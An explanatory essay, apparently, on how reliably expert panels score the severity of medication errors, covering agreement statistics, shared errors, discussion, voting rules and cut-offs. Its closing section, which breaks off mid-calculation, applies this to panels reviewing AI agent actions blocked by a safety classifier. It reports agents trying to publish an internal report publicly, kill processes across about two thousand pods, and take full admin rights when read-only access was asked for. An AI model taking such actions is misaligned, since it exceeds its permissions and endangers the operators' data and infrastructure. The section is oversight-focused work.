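Pharmacists were slightly more consistent than physicians or nurses. According to Walsh and colleagues, two pharmacists could replace three physicians with the same reliability, 0.83. The formula for one judge then gives a reliability of about 0.71 for a pharmacist and 0.62 for a physician. The advantage is useful, but there were so few people from each profession that one erratic physician could account for it.

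Which profession did best also depended on the measure. Pharmacists did best in the generalizability analysis, but nurses did best by kappa. *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, an earlier report of the same study, gives kappa within a profession as moderate to good for nurses and fair to good for physicians and pharmacists.

This can happen if the pharmacists ranked the events alike but set the boundaries between categories in different places, which lowers kappa but has little effect on the generalizability coefficient. Pharmacists also come first in Bourne's figures, which are likewise correlations. A hospital therefore has some reason to prefer pharmacists for ranking errors, but not for choosing the same category.

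Kappa across all nine clinicians was only fair for medication events and blood transfusions, the lowest level for any type of event, and good for infections. The projected reliability reached 0.85 with more than two raters, but this is an average over all eight types. Three judges, or two pharmacists, may not be as reliable in a hospital that scores only medication errors.

Experts were slightly more consistent overall, but more experience did not always bring higher reliability. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* reports two large surveys of American quality, risk and safety managers, who scored nine scenarios. Kappa for the second version of the scale was 0.47 among all respondents and 0.58 among the more experienced ones, which is still only moderate agreement.

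Thompson found no significant difference in total harm scores across five ranges of experience, or between people with and without training in risk assessment. There was some sign that trained people's scores varied less. This is worth testing further because a hospital can train judges much faster than they can gain years of experience.

### A mixed panel or a single profession

The argument for using only pharmacists is that a hospital may need fewer judges and their scores will be easier to compare over time. A reason to include doctors and nurses is that pharmacists may agree with each other because they share a view that the other professions don't hold. Bourne and colleagues concluded from the differences they found that assessments need several professions' perspectives.

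The illustrative cases A to D show what is at stake. Their remainder component is 4 for one judge. Suppose that half of it comes from views that members of a profession share about particular errors, and the other half from individual opinions and noise. Averaging three pharmacists reduces only the individual half, because all three hold the shared views. The error variance is 2 + 2/3 = 2.67, so the coefficient for ranking the errors as judges from all professions would is

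5.33 / (5.33 + 2.67) = 0.67

If the panel has one pharmacist, one doctor and one nurse, and their professions' views are independent, averaging reduces both halves. The error variance is 4/3 = 1.33, and the coefficient is

5.33 / (5.33 + 1.33) = 0.80

Now suppose that the hospital checks its three pharmacists against three other pharmacists. Both panels hold the same professional views, so those views look like real differences between the errors:

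(5.33 + 2) / (5.33 + 2 + 0.67) = 0.92

Both calculations use the same pharmacists' scores. These scores predict other pharmacists' judgments very well, but those of a wider group of clinicians only moderately well. The high correlations within professions in Bourne's study have the same limitation.

Mixing professions would gain much less if shared views made up only a tenth of the illustrative remainder. Three pharmacists would then reach 0.77, just below the mixed panel's 0.80. Dean and Barber's result suggests that the share is small for ordinary lists of medication errors. It could be larger for a list that includes optimisations, because nurses and pharmacists changed places in Bourne's study.

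A panel from a single profession is therefore reasonable for ranking a hospital's own errors, especially if a shared scoring exercise has shown that other professions rank them similarly. A mixed panel is safer when the hospital will take the scores at face value, or when doctors and nurses will have to act on them, because the scores then don't depend on how harshly one profession judges.

Mixing professions does not make up for too few judges or poor agreement between them. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, two multidisciplinary teams judged whether 20 adverse drug reactions had been avoidable. Members said a full assessment needed a mixture of professions, but the teams agreed on only 13 cases, with a kappa of 0.29. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.62, so the teams' agreement may have been no better than chance or fairly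 good.

A mixed panel also needs the same mix of professions each time. If a hospital replaced the doctor on a panel of three with a second nurse, Bourne's averages suggest that the panel score would rise by about 0.18 points on the five-point scale, even if the errors were no worse. The choice of a fourth judge matters less. *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study* used a Brazilian panel of two pharmacists, a physician and a nurse. By Bourne's averages, adding the second pharmacist would hardly change the mean, because pharmacists graded errors about midway between doctors and nurses. Adding a second doctor or nurse instead would move it by about 0.07 points. But the two pharmacists carry half the weight in the panel score, so any view they share about a particular drug counts twice as much as the physician's or the nurse's.

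## Errors that the whole panel shares

A shared error is a misjudgement that all members of a panel make in the same direction on the same case. Averaging the scores does not reduce it, because averaging only reduces errors that judges make in different directions. If all four judges on a panel score a morphine overdose two points too high, the panel score is also two points too high, and adding a fifth judge who makes the same mistake does not change that.

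Generalizability theory counts a shared error as a real difference between cases. In the illustrative table of cases A to D, the judges gave case C a 4, an 8 and a 6. Suppose C involves an opioid and all three judges learned a rule of thumb that overstates the danger by two points. Without the rule, they would have given it a 2, a 6 and a 4. The gaps between the judges are the same in both sets of scores, so the remainder component stays at 4. But the rule raises the mean for C from 4 to 6 and the case component from 5.00 to 5.33, because the calculation treats the two extra points as part of C's severity.

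### A higher coefficient for a less accurate score

Now suppose that a larger set of cases has the same illustrative components, and that 1.33 of the 5.33 in the case component is shared error unrelated to true severity. True severity here means the average harm that the error would do to many typical patients. It accounts for the other 4. With three judges, the hospital would calculate

generalizability coefficient = 5.33 / (5.33 + 4/3) = 0.80

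This is the usual target. But the squared correlation between the panel scores and true severity, which is the share of the variance in panel scores that true severity explains, is

4 / (4 + 1.33 + 4/3) = 0.60

Adding judges shrinks only the last term, so the squared correlation can never pass 4/5.33 = 0.75. The last two columns below give the typical size of the error in scale points, leaving out constant harshness:

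| Judges | Coefficient | Squared correlation with true severity | Standard error the hospital would calculate | Error against true severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.2 |

A hospital that went from three judges to twelve would reduce its real error by only about a fifth, but would think it had halved it.

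If the same three judges had no shared error, the case component would be 4, and the coefficient and the squared correlation would both be 4/(4 + 4/3) = 0.75. The shared error therefore raises the coefficient from 0.75 to 0.80 but lowers the squared correlation from 0.75 to 0.60. A hospital that chose between two panels by their coefficients could pick the less accurate one.

Shared errors don't always raise the coefficient. If all the judges underestimate the most serious medication errors and overestimate the trivial ones, the scores cluster in the middle of the scale and the case component shrinks. If all the judges score every case one point too low, only the grand mean changes, and the generalizability and dependability coefficients stay the same.

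More elaborate statistics don't reveal errors that the whole panel shares. In a study by Forster and colleagues, 30 physicians never all agreed that any one case was an adverse event. The researchers estimated each physician's accuracy with latent class analysis, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. In its usual form, this method assumes that judges make their mistakes independently for any given true answer. A mistake they all make therefore looks like the correct answer, and finding it takes information from outside the panel.

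### Information that every judge lacks

Judges who read the same description also lack the same facts. In one case on the University of Bath form, a patient who should have had 600 mg of lithium carbonate received a single dose of 1,200 mg. The danger depends heavily on how well the patient's kidneys remove lithium, but the form gives neither kidney function nor blood lithium level. Most judges will probably assume normal kidney function. If the patients who receive double doses on real wards are often old and have weaker kidneys, the whole panel will score the error too low.

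The definitions on a form can also push all the judges in the same direction. The second scale on the Bath form describes "moderate" harm partly as a wrong drug or dose given "with potential adverse effects", which fits almost any overdose. Judges who follow the wording closely may all rate a small overdose as moderate, and so agree well.

Panels that assess actual harm have the same difficulty. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, the trial at an Australian children's hospital, panel members assessed each child from the same case report, which the research team had prepared from the records. For more than 80% of the prescribing errors, there was no sign that ward staff had noticed the error, so they had rarely ordered the tests or monitoring that might have revealed an effect. The panel generally assumed that no harm had occurred if none was documented.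 It found evidence of harm in 21 of 172 patients, and the researchers think the true rate was probably higher. A second panel using the same reports and assumption would probably have reached a similar figure.

### Scores for cases with known outcomes

The main evidence that severity scores are accurate comes from cases whose outcomes researchers already knew. Dean and Barber used 16 such cases from published reports and found a clear relationship between the scores and the outcomes. Taxis, Dean and Barber made a similar check in Germany. The Brazilian study, *Validation of a method to assess the severity of medication administration errors*, also used 16 such cases and describes the judges' assessments as "largely in line" with the outcomes.

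The Bath study, *Validity and reliability of a method to estimate the potential harm*, reports the clearest result. Fifteen of its 50 errors had known outcomes, and on both scales mean scores rose with the severity of the outcome, with no overlap between outcome categories.

These results rule out the worst possibility, that judges agree about something unrelated to harm. But the three studies are less independent than they look, because the German judges scored cases from the British study, the Brazilian researchers copied its design, and Bryony Dean Franklin, who developed the scale with Barber, worked on all three.

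The larger weakness is that published cases are easy to tell apart. Journals are more likely to print an error that killed someone, or one that surprisingly did no damage, than one that made a patient drowsy for an afternoon. Suppose 15 cases fall into three groups of five, with true severities of 1, 5 and 9, and 30 judges score them with the illustrative shared error. If the errors are normally distributed, the panel's scores for the three groups will be free of overlap about seven times in ten. So a panel whose squared correlation with true severity can't exceed 0.75 on its ordinary cases would usually pass this test.

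Sixteen cases are also too few to measure accuracy well. With 16 cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for a squared correlation of 0.60 runs from about 0.20 to 0.84. All 16 outcomes in the Brazilian study were harmful, so the study couldn't test whether the judges overrate harmless errors, which are common among the errors pharmacists intercept.

The person who writes the description can make the test even easier. A published report of a lithium overdose that harmed the patient will probably mention the patient's weak kidneys, because the writer knows they mattered. Someone describing an intercepted overdose has no harm to explain and may leave the kidneys out.

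Studies of other tools give less consistent results. Forrey, Pedersen and Schneider compared judgments of potential harm with actual harm and found that 74% matched on the original NCC MERP index and 81% to 84% on their version with merged categories. Merging categories makes matches more likely, just as it raises kappa. Ridley and colleagues (2004) found no relationship between the potential harm of prescribing errors and the apparent actual harm.

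Ridley's result doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. Staff who notice a dangerous error will usually stop the drug, watch the patient or give an antidote, whereas they may let a trivial one run its course. If they do this well, the most dangerous errors cause little actual harm, and even perfect scores of potential harm would not predict outcomes. The relationship would also be weaker if nobody had looked for the harm, as with the Australian panel. For the same reasons, recorded outcomes can't confirm the scores either, at least for errors that staff noticed in time to treat.

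A better test would collect errors that reached patients and went unnoticed until later, whatever the outcome, and group them by kind. Someone who didn't know the outcomes would write the descriptions, and the researchers would compare the panel's scores with the average outcome for each kind of error. This would require many hospitals and careful records, and would still leave out the kinds of errors that are almost always caught.

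### Lower scores in Germany than in Britain

Judges in Germany scored the same cases significantly lower than judges in the UK did. Both groups were reliable by the usual standard, but the researchers could not have known from the German reliability coefficient that British judges would score higher.

At least one of the two averages must be wrong unless the cases describe different dangers or different patients in the two countries, which is possible. A German nurse who imagines a typical patient may picture different monitoring, staffing or usual doses, and an error could really be less dangerous on that ward. Alternatively, the judges in each country may have learned different habits about what deserves an 8. The scores alone can't separate these explanations, because judges in the same country share both a picture of the ward and a set of scoring habits.

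If separate German and British panels each score only their own country's errors, their scores can't show which country's hospitals make worse errors. Similarly, two hospitals can't compare their averages if each scores only its own errors.

### Agreement after discussion

Hospitals often deal with disagreement between judges by asking them to discuss it. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* (Okoniewska, Santana and colleagues, 2016), three physicians judged whether the problems that Canadian patients reported after leaving hospital came from their medical care or their illness. At least two physicians reviewed each of the 369 cases independently, and pairs who disagreed could meet and rate the case again.

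| Pair | Agreement before | Kappa before | Agreement after | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians 1 and 2 | 65.3% | 0.30 | 87.3% | 0.62 |
| Physicians 2 and 3 | 75.2% | 0.33 | 85.5% | 0.76 |
| Physicians 1 and 3 | 52.4% | 0.14 | 85.2% | 0.67 |

The physicians were judging cause rather than severity, but the change was strikingly large. They still disagreed on 30 cases after meeting, and the third physician decided those. The later kappas measure agreement between two people who had just met to settle their differences. Okoniewska and colleagues didn't test whether a different pair would have reached the same answers after its own discussion.

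An earlier experiment with 13 board-certified physicians tested this. They reviewed 95 records of hospital patients with seriously abnormal blood test results, such as very high potassium. Working alone, each physician first rated how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been. Then they discussed each record in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated it again.

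Reliability on the question of cause rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between physicians from different pairs. On quality of care, it rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs and from 0.14 to 0.17 across pairs. The researchers called the improvement within pairs illusory.

If each coefficient is read as a share of the variance in one physician's ratings, the figures show roughly where the disagreement went:

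| Rating | Common to all physicians | Common only to the two partners | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, before discussion | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Cause, after discussion | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Quality of care, before discussion | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Quality of care, after discussion | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Discussion nearly halved the individual error in ratings of cause, but most of that reduction became error shared by the two partners, which averaging their ratings can't remove. The partners already shared some error before they discussed a record, probably because they had grown used to each other's reasoning on earlier records.

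The same figures give the reliability of a pair's average, judged against the average of another pair:

reliability of a pair's average = reliability across pairs / ((1 + reliability within pairs) / 2)

For cause, this is 0.49 before discussion and 0.47 after. For quality of care, it is 0.21 before and 0.22 after. A hospital that skipped the meetings and averaged the two original ratings would have done about as well.

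Zegers and colleagues found much the same with pairs of physicians in Dutch hospitals. Neither study was about the severity of medication errors, and a short description of an error gives reviewers less to discuss than a full medical record. But a full record also contains more facts that one reader could miss, so discussion had a good chance to help in these studies.

A team can also keep its shared view for a long time. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, an expert team judged the same cases twice, a year apart. For the events it found both times, its two sets of judgments on cause, preventability and severity agreed with kappas of 0.67 to 0.93. A hospital could mistake this consistency for accuracy, but another team had often disagreed with the first about whether an adverse drug event had occurred at all.

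### Training towards a standard

Training can have the same effect as discussion if the judges learn one person's opinions. In the Australian trial, the pharmacists practised together until they agreed closely. The researchers tested the others against the most experienced pharmacist, whom they treated as the gold standard. If she overrated some kind of error, a trainee who learned to overrate it would have scored better on the test. The researchers published no kappa from before the training, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement the training produced.

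An answer key made independently of the judges can show whether they are becoming more accurate as well as agreeing more with each other. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the reliability of the criteria for assessing prescription quality*, gave 14 Chinese pharmacists three sets of test prescriptions, six months apart. Each faulty prescription had exactly one planted mistake, such as a missing diagnosis or an unsuitable dose. Two experienced pharmacists wrote the answers and three senior ones checked them.

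| Test | Median kappa with the answer key | Kappa among the pharmacists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 61.2% |
| March 2020 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 65.8% |
| September 2020 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 80.5% |

Agreement and accuracy rose together, with the large gain on the third test. The pharmacists hadn't taken a training course before that test, but they had learned a month earlier that the results would count in their performance appraisals. They may have studied harder or read more carefully. The set may also have been easier, and because every pharmacist had the same warning, there was no unwarned group to help separate the two explanations.

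Comparing the two kappas gives a rough check for shared mistakes. If pharmacists made their mistakes independently, the kappa between any two of them would be about the square of their kappa with the answer key, or 0.37, 0.44 and 0.64 in the three tests. The actual values were slightly higher in all three, which suggests that most mistakes were individual and a few were shared. The calculation is approximate because there are so many kinds of mistake.

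Researchers can't check severity scores in this way, because intercepted errors have no known correct score. Tan and colleagues therefore give some reason to reward careful work, but less reason to think that training judges to agree on severity would make them more accurate.

### Independent scores first, discussion afterwards

The Australian harm panel used the Harm Associated with Medication Error Classification (HAMEC). Its developers recommend a panel of at least three members from several professions, who reach a majority decision through a discussion led by a chairperson. When rating potential harm, the members assume that nobody noticed the error and that it reached the patient.

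This process has good reasons behind it. HAMEC sorts harm into categories, which can't be averaged, and members from different professions know different things. Suppose three judges score the Oramorph error at 8, 8 and 2 (again, made-up figures) because the third misread the concentrated solution as the ordinary one. The mean of 6 still includes the effect of that mistake, which a short conversation would correct.

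But the same three scores could arise if only the third judge noticed that the patient had taken large doses of morphine for years. The panel might then settle on 8 by majority, especially if the chairperson was one of the other two judges. All three judges would agree after the discussion, but they would have discarded the panel's best score.

In the extreme case, all the judges adopt one member's opinion. With the illustrative components, the panel's ranking would be only as reliable as that member's, 0.57, even with 20 judges. A coefficient calculated from their final scores would be 1.00, because there would be no disagreement to count as error.

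The person who presents a case may have particular influence. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* describes a hospital committee that reviewed the same records twice. The committee's judgments of whether an adverse event was preventable were inconsistent between the two reviews. The researchers suspected that the presenter might sway the committee, so they compared cases that the same specialist presented both times with cases that a different specialist presented the second time.

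A hospital can keep most of the benefit of discussion by asking for independent scores first. Each judge scores the case alone and writes down the main assumption behind the score, such as normal kidneys or no previous use of morphine. Once somebody has recorded the scores, the judges discuss the case and may change their scores, stating which fact changed their minds. The Canadian physicians and the members of the Australian harm panel worked alone before they met.

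The hospital should keep the judges' scores from both before and after discussion. Variance components and coefficients should come from the scores before discussion, because only those can show how much the judges disagree. The scores after discussion may estimate severity better when a judge had misread the dose. If a judge changed a score without learning a new fact, the original is probably worth keeping. To find out how reliable its discussed scores are, the hospital needs to have two panels discuss the same cases separately and compare their scores.

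Judges who use HAMEC or another set of categories can also choose independently. With three judges, the hospital can take the middle choice, even if all three choose differently.

Most panels would save time by discussing only the cases on which their judges disagree, as the Canadian physicians did, but they would miss shared errors, which produce similar scores. A hospital could also send a few of the cases on which its judges agreed to someone with different knowledge, such as a toxicologist who treats overdoses, and ask for a score before revealing the panel's.

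## Turning panel scores into verdicts

A hospital that has ranked its intercepted errors still has to decide which ones to act on. It might investigate every error the panel considers severe, or withdraw a look-alike bottle once a mix-up involving it scores high enough. These decisions need a cut-off, and a panel that ranks errors reliably can still put a particular error on the wrong side of it.

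Researchers who use the 0 to 10 scale usually call a mean score below 3 minor, a score from 3 to 7 moderate and a score above 7 severe. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues, 2019) applied these bands to errors made in emergencies staged with a mannequin baby. Fifteen teams of two doctors and two nurses gave 180 doses in total and made errors with 52. Five experts scored the errors: two paediatric intensivists, a paediatric anaesthetist, a senior nurse and a senior pharmacist. By mean score, 30 errors were minor, 16 moderate and six severe.

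Two of the errors involved phenytoin, a drug for seizures. One team gave it undiluted at four times the recommended rate, an error that scored 7.2 and counted as severe. Another gave it at less than a hundredth of the recommended rate, which scored 6.9 and counted as moderate. A cut-off of 7.5 would have reduced the number of severe errors from six to three, and a cut-off of 6.5 would have raised it to eight.

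In *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*, the panel's average score had a reliability of 0.93, but it fell in the right severity band for only 13 of the 15 errors with known outcomes. One error with a severe outcome scored only 6.6. Ordinary errors are closer together in severity, so the panel may well have put a larger share of them in the wrong band.

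In that trial, nurses prepared an infusion using either the current instructions or a rewritten version. The main result was the share of nurses who made at least one moderate or severe error related to the instructions. It was 59% with the current version and 49% with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share who made no instruction-related errors of any severity rose from 20% to 48%. The two results differ because 28 of 133 nurses using the current instructions made only minor errors, compared with five of 140 using the new ones. The panel scored each kind of error once, so moving one common error across the cut-off of 3 could have changed the result for many nurses.

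### The standard error of a panel score

The standard error of a panel score is its typical distance from the universe score (the average from all possible judges). A cut-off takes scores at face value, so harshness counts as error. With the illustrative components, the standard errors are

one judge: √(3 + 4) = 2.65 points

three judges: √(7 / 3) = 1.53 points

With three judges, about 95% of panel scores lie within 3 points (1.96 standard errors) of the universe score. A panel score of 6 is therefore compatible with a universe score anywhere from 3 to 9. Narrowing that range to 1 point either side would take 27 judges.

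To find the chance that an error with a panel score of 6 belongs above 7, divide the distance to the cut-off by the standard error:

(7 − 6) / 1.53 = 0.65

The chance is roughly 26%, the proportion of a normal distribution that lies more than 0.65 standard errors above its centre. This assumes that the judges' errors are normally distributed and that the hospital knows nothing about the case except its score. It also treats the universe score as correct, which it isn't if the judges share an error.

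A hospital usually does know something else, namely how severe its errors tend to be. In the illustrative example, the average is 5 and the dependability coefficient for three judges is 0.70. The best estimate for an error that scored 6 is then

5 + 0.70 × (6 − 5) = 5.7

The standard error of this estimate is 1.27, and the chance that the medication error belongs above 7 falls to about 15%. The estimate moves towards the average because a score above the average is more likely to have come from judges who scored too high than too low.

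For the same reason, an error that scores just above 7 probably has a true severity below 7. With these illustrative figures, the panel score has to reach about 7.9 before the error is more likely than not to be severe.

In *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study*, a panel of four put 17 of 203 errors in the severe band. The highest panel score was 7.7 and the average was 5.2. Even if the panel's reliability coefficient was 0.80, the best estimate of the top-scoring error's true score is 5.2 + 0.80 × 2.5 = 7.2, with a standard error of about 0.5. There is therefore roughly a one in three chance that the error was only moderate, before allowing for any harshness in the panel's scoring.

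### Yes-or-no votes

Some panels vote instead of averaging scores. In the study by Forster and colleagues, 30 physicians rated 319 cases on a six-point scale, and a rating of 4 or more counted as a vote that the case was an adverse event. The physicians judged cause rather than severity, so the figures illustrate how votes combine but don't measure the accuracy of a severity panel.

The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26. Individual physicians voted yes in from 7% to 68% of the cases. No case got more than 28 yes votes.

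The latent class analysis that Forster and colleagues used supposes that every case belongs to one of two hidden groups, adverse events and other outcomes. It then looks for three quantities:

- **Prevalence** is the share of cases that are adverse events.
- **Sensitivity** is the chance that a physician votes yes on an adverse event.
- **Specificity** is the chance that a physician votes no on any other outcome.

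Each combination of values predicts how often each pattern of physicians' votes would occur. A computer searches for the combination that makes the actual votes most probable. If the physicians make their mistakes independently, any agreement beyond chance must come from differences between the cases, so the pattern of agreement is evidence about the hidden groups.

For an average physician, sensitivity was 0.64 and specificity was 0.83. The prevalence is 47.6% in the abstract and 46.4% in the results section, but the difference barely affects what follows.

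Bayes' rule turns these estimates into the chance that a case is an adverse event. The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. At a prevalence of 47.6%, the odds before anyone votes are 0.476/0.524 = 0.91. Each yes vote multiplies the odds by 0.64/0.17 = 3.76, and each no vote multiplies them by 0.36/0.83 = 0.43. For three judges this gives

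three yes votes: 0.91 × 3.76³ = 48, a chance of 48/49 = 98%

two yes votes and one no: 0.91 × 3.76² × 0.43 = 5.5, a chance of 5.5/6.5 = 85%

If only 5% of the cases are adverse events, the odds start at 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, and the same votes mean much less:

| Yes votes from three judges | Chance at 47.6% prevalence | Chance at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 74% |
| 2 | 85% | 24% |
| 1 | 39% | 4% |
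| 0 | 7% | 0.4% |

The judges are equally accurate in both columns. At 5% there are 19 other outcomes for every adverse event, so even a small share of mistaken votes produces many false alarms.

Forster and colleagues also worked out how many yes votes a panel needs to reach a given level of certainty. The last column below repeats the calculation for a prevalence of 5%:

| Judges | Votes for 50% certainty | Votes for 75% | Votes for 95% | Votes for 95% at 5% prevalence |
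|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Not possible | Not possible |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Not possible |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Not possible |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 15 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Low prevalence is common in practice. Okoniewska and colleagues also asked physicians whether care had caused patients' problems, and 29 of 369 cases (7.9%) received a final rating of adverse event. At that prevalence, a case with three yes votes would have an 82% probability of being a true adverse event, and a case with two would have a 34% probability. In the neonatal units that Basil and colleagues studied, the panel judged 30 of 1,288 medication errors (2.3%) to be severe. If judges of severity were as accurate as Forster's physicians, which nobody has shown, the probability that an error was truly severe would be 56% with three yes votes and only 13% with two.

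A hospital would do better to estimate its own judges' accuracy, but latent class analysis, one way to do this, works poorly when severe cases are rare. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, found in simulations that estimates of prevalence and sensitivity could be very unreliable when prevalence was low, the sample was small and no case's true status was known.

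### Whether judges err independently

The percentages above depend on the judges making their mistakes independently, and Forster's data suggest that they don't. The physicians unanimously voted no on seven cases. With a specificity of 0.83, the chance that 30 independent physicians would all vote no on a case that isn't an adverse event is 0.83³⁰, or about 0.4%. At that rate, fewer than one of the 319 cases would be expected to get a unanimous no. Using each physician's own estimated specificity lowers the expected number to about 0.3.

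There were also fewer yes majorities than expected. If 46.4% of the cases were adverse events and each physician had a 0.64 chance of recognising one, about 140 cases should have got a majority of yes votes, but only 111 did. The cases seem to range from outcomes that care obviously didn't cause to ones where it played a large part, with physicians agreeing more at the ends. Forster and colleagues also suggest that care may contribute to an outcome by degrees. Severity varies by degrees too, so the same problem should affect votes on whether an error is severe.

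Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, explain that severe disease is often easier to detect, so several medical tests are more likely to find it together. They reanalysed five tests for the infection melioidosis in 320 Thai patients, and the model that assumed the tests were independent fitted worst. But in their simulations, assuming independence was still much better than treating one imperfect test as always right.

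Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to detect or miss the same patients. A model that assumed independence usually overestimated the sensitivity of those two, by a median of 0.094, and underestimated prevalence. The usual checks helped little. Plots meant to identify the linked pair did so only 12% of the time and indicated an unlinked pair 65% of the time.

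Even a few misleading cases can make a unanimous vote much less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that one harmless error in twenty looks dangerous, and each judge has an 80% chance of voting yes on it, compared with about 14% on the other harmless errors. Average specificity is still 0.83. But at 5% prevalence, the probability that an error with three yes votes is harmful is now 33% instead of 74%, because many of the unanimous votes concern harmless errors that mislead everyone.

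Mammograms allow a better test because researchers can find out who had cancer. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) combined independent readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. A single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without for further tests. If radiologists erred independently, a majority of five would recall about 91% of the first group and 21% of the second.

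The real groups of five did less well. When Wolf and colleagues chose a vote threshold that kept false alarms near one radiologist's rate, the groups found 86.1% of the cancers. When they instead kept the share of cancers found near 76.2%, false alarms fell only to 22.6%. Independent judges would have beaten both figures at once. The real groups probably fell short because some cancers are hard for anyone to see and some healthy tissue looks suspicious to everyone. Combining readings still clearly helped, and most of the benefit came from the first nine radiologists.

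### When a missed severe case costs more

If a panel misses a severe medication error, the hospital may leave the cause in place until another patient is harmed, whereas a false alarm takes some hours to investigate. The rule for combining the judges' scores should therefore treat a missed severe error as worse than a false alarm.

Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 errors with the illustrative components and an average severity of 5. If everything is normally distributed, 193 of them belong above 7. Three judges score each error, and a missed severe error costs as much as five false alarms (an arbitrary figure):

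| Rule for calling an error severe | Severe errors missed | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score above 7 | 48 | 90 | 330 |
| Majority: at least two scores above 7 | 53 | 105 | 370 |
| Unanimity: all three scores above 7 | 129 | 16 | 661 |
| At least one score above 7 | 10 | 344 | 394 |
| Mean score above 6 | 20 | 186 | 286 |

The mean score is better than a majority vote on both counts, because a 7.5 and a 10 count the same in a vote. The advantage is small, though, and depends on no judge making a large mistake. When one judge misread the Oramorph solution and the scores were 8, 8 and 2, the error would have been rated severe by majority vote but not by the mean, which was 6.

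Requiring unanimity misses two-thirds of the severe errors, so it's a poor way to decide what to investigate. It might suit decisions where a false alarm does more harm than a missed error, such as whether to discipline a nurse. Acting on a single high score misses very few severe errors, but about two-thirds of the errors it flags aren't severe.

Lowering the cut-off for the mean gives the lowest loss of any rule in the table. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should investigate whenever the chance that an error is severe exceeds 1/(1 + k). For k = 5 that threshold is 17%, which corresponds to a mean score of about 6.1 in this example. For k = 10 it is 9%, or a score of about 5.4. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off rises to 7.9, where an error is as likely as not to be severe. The boundary between moderate and severe can stay at 7 throughout, because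 the hospital is changing only the score at which it acts.

Panels that can only vote can make a similar adjustment by changing how many yes votes they require. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows mathematically that the required share of yes votes should lie between the judges' false-alarm rate and their sensitivity. Requiring a majority is therefore too strict when judges' sensitivity is below 50%. One of Forster's physicians had an estimated sensitivity of 0.25 and a false-alarm rate of 0.08. Three independent judges like that would find only 16% of adverse events by majority vote, compared with 25% for one judge alone. Acting on a single yes vote would find 58%, with false alarms in 23% of cases without an adverse event.

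Marshall and colleagues also conclude that groups should usually require fewer votes when false alarms have serious consequences, because their model assumes that each judge has already become more cautious to avoid them. Judges on a severity panel should estimate only the harm, and leave whoever sets the cut-off to weigh the consequences of misses and false alarms. If the judges raise their scores to be on the safe side and the hospital also lowers its cut-off, they will allow for the consequences of a miss twice.

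Some panels also consider minority ratings. *How safe are our paediatric emergency departments?*, a study protocol, has three physicians independently rate each case on the six-point scale that Forster's physicians used. A case counts as an adverse event if at least two physicians rate it 4 or more. If one physician rates it 5 or 6 and the other two rate it below 4, they discuss the case and reconsider. This should recover some of the cases that a majority vote would miss, without counting every case that only one physician rates 4 or more.

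A rule that requires more than a majority can leave a case without a verdict. Kurttila and colleagues recorded no consensus on an error in which somebody confused a prepared potassium solution with adrenaline. The median rating corresponded to permanent harm, but only four of the seven experts agreed on the band, and their ratings were widely spread. A hospital that investigated only errors with a consensus would not have investigated this one. Hospitals could ask more judges to score cases near the cut-off, where extra scores are most likely to change the decision.

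## Staffing a panel that reviews blocked agent actions

A company that runs AI agents could ask a panel to score blocked actions for three purposes, each of which calls for a different way of assigning judges. It might need a verdict on each action, to decide whether an engineer should investigate it. It might need a ranking, so that engineers can start with the most severe actions. Or it might need the average severity of many actions, to check whether its agents are attempting more dangerous things than they did last month.

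Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three blocked actions of the kind such a panel would score. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks risky commands from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, before they run. One agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. Another tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (the units in which a cluster runs software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A third was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped all three, so the panel would have to judge how severe each would have been.

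### Verdicts, rankings and averages

Suppose that the company can pay for 400 scores, and that the illustrative components from cases A to D apply: 5.33 for cases, 3 for judges and 4 for the remainder. If the actions are a random sample from a much larger number, the variance of their average score is

case component / number of actions + judge component / number of judges + remainder component / number of scores

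With four judges who all score the same 100 actions, this comes to

5.33/100 + 3/4 + 4/400 = 0.81

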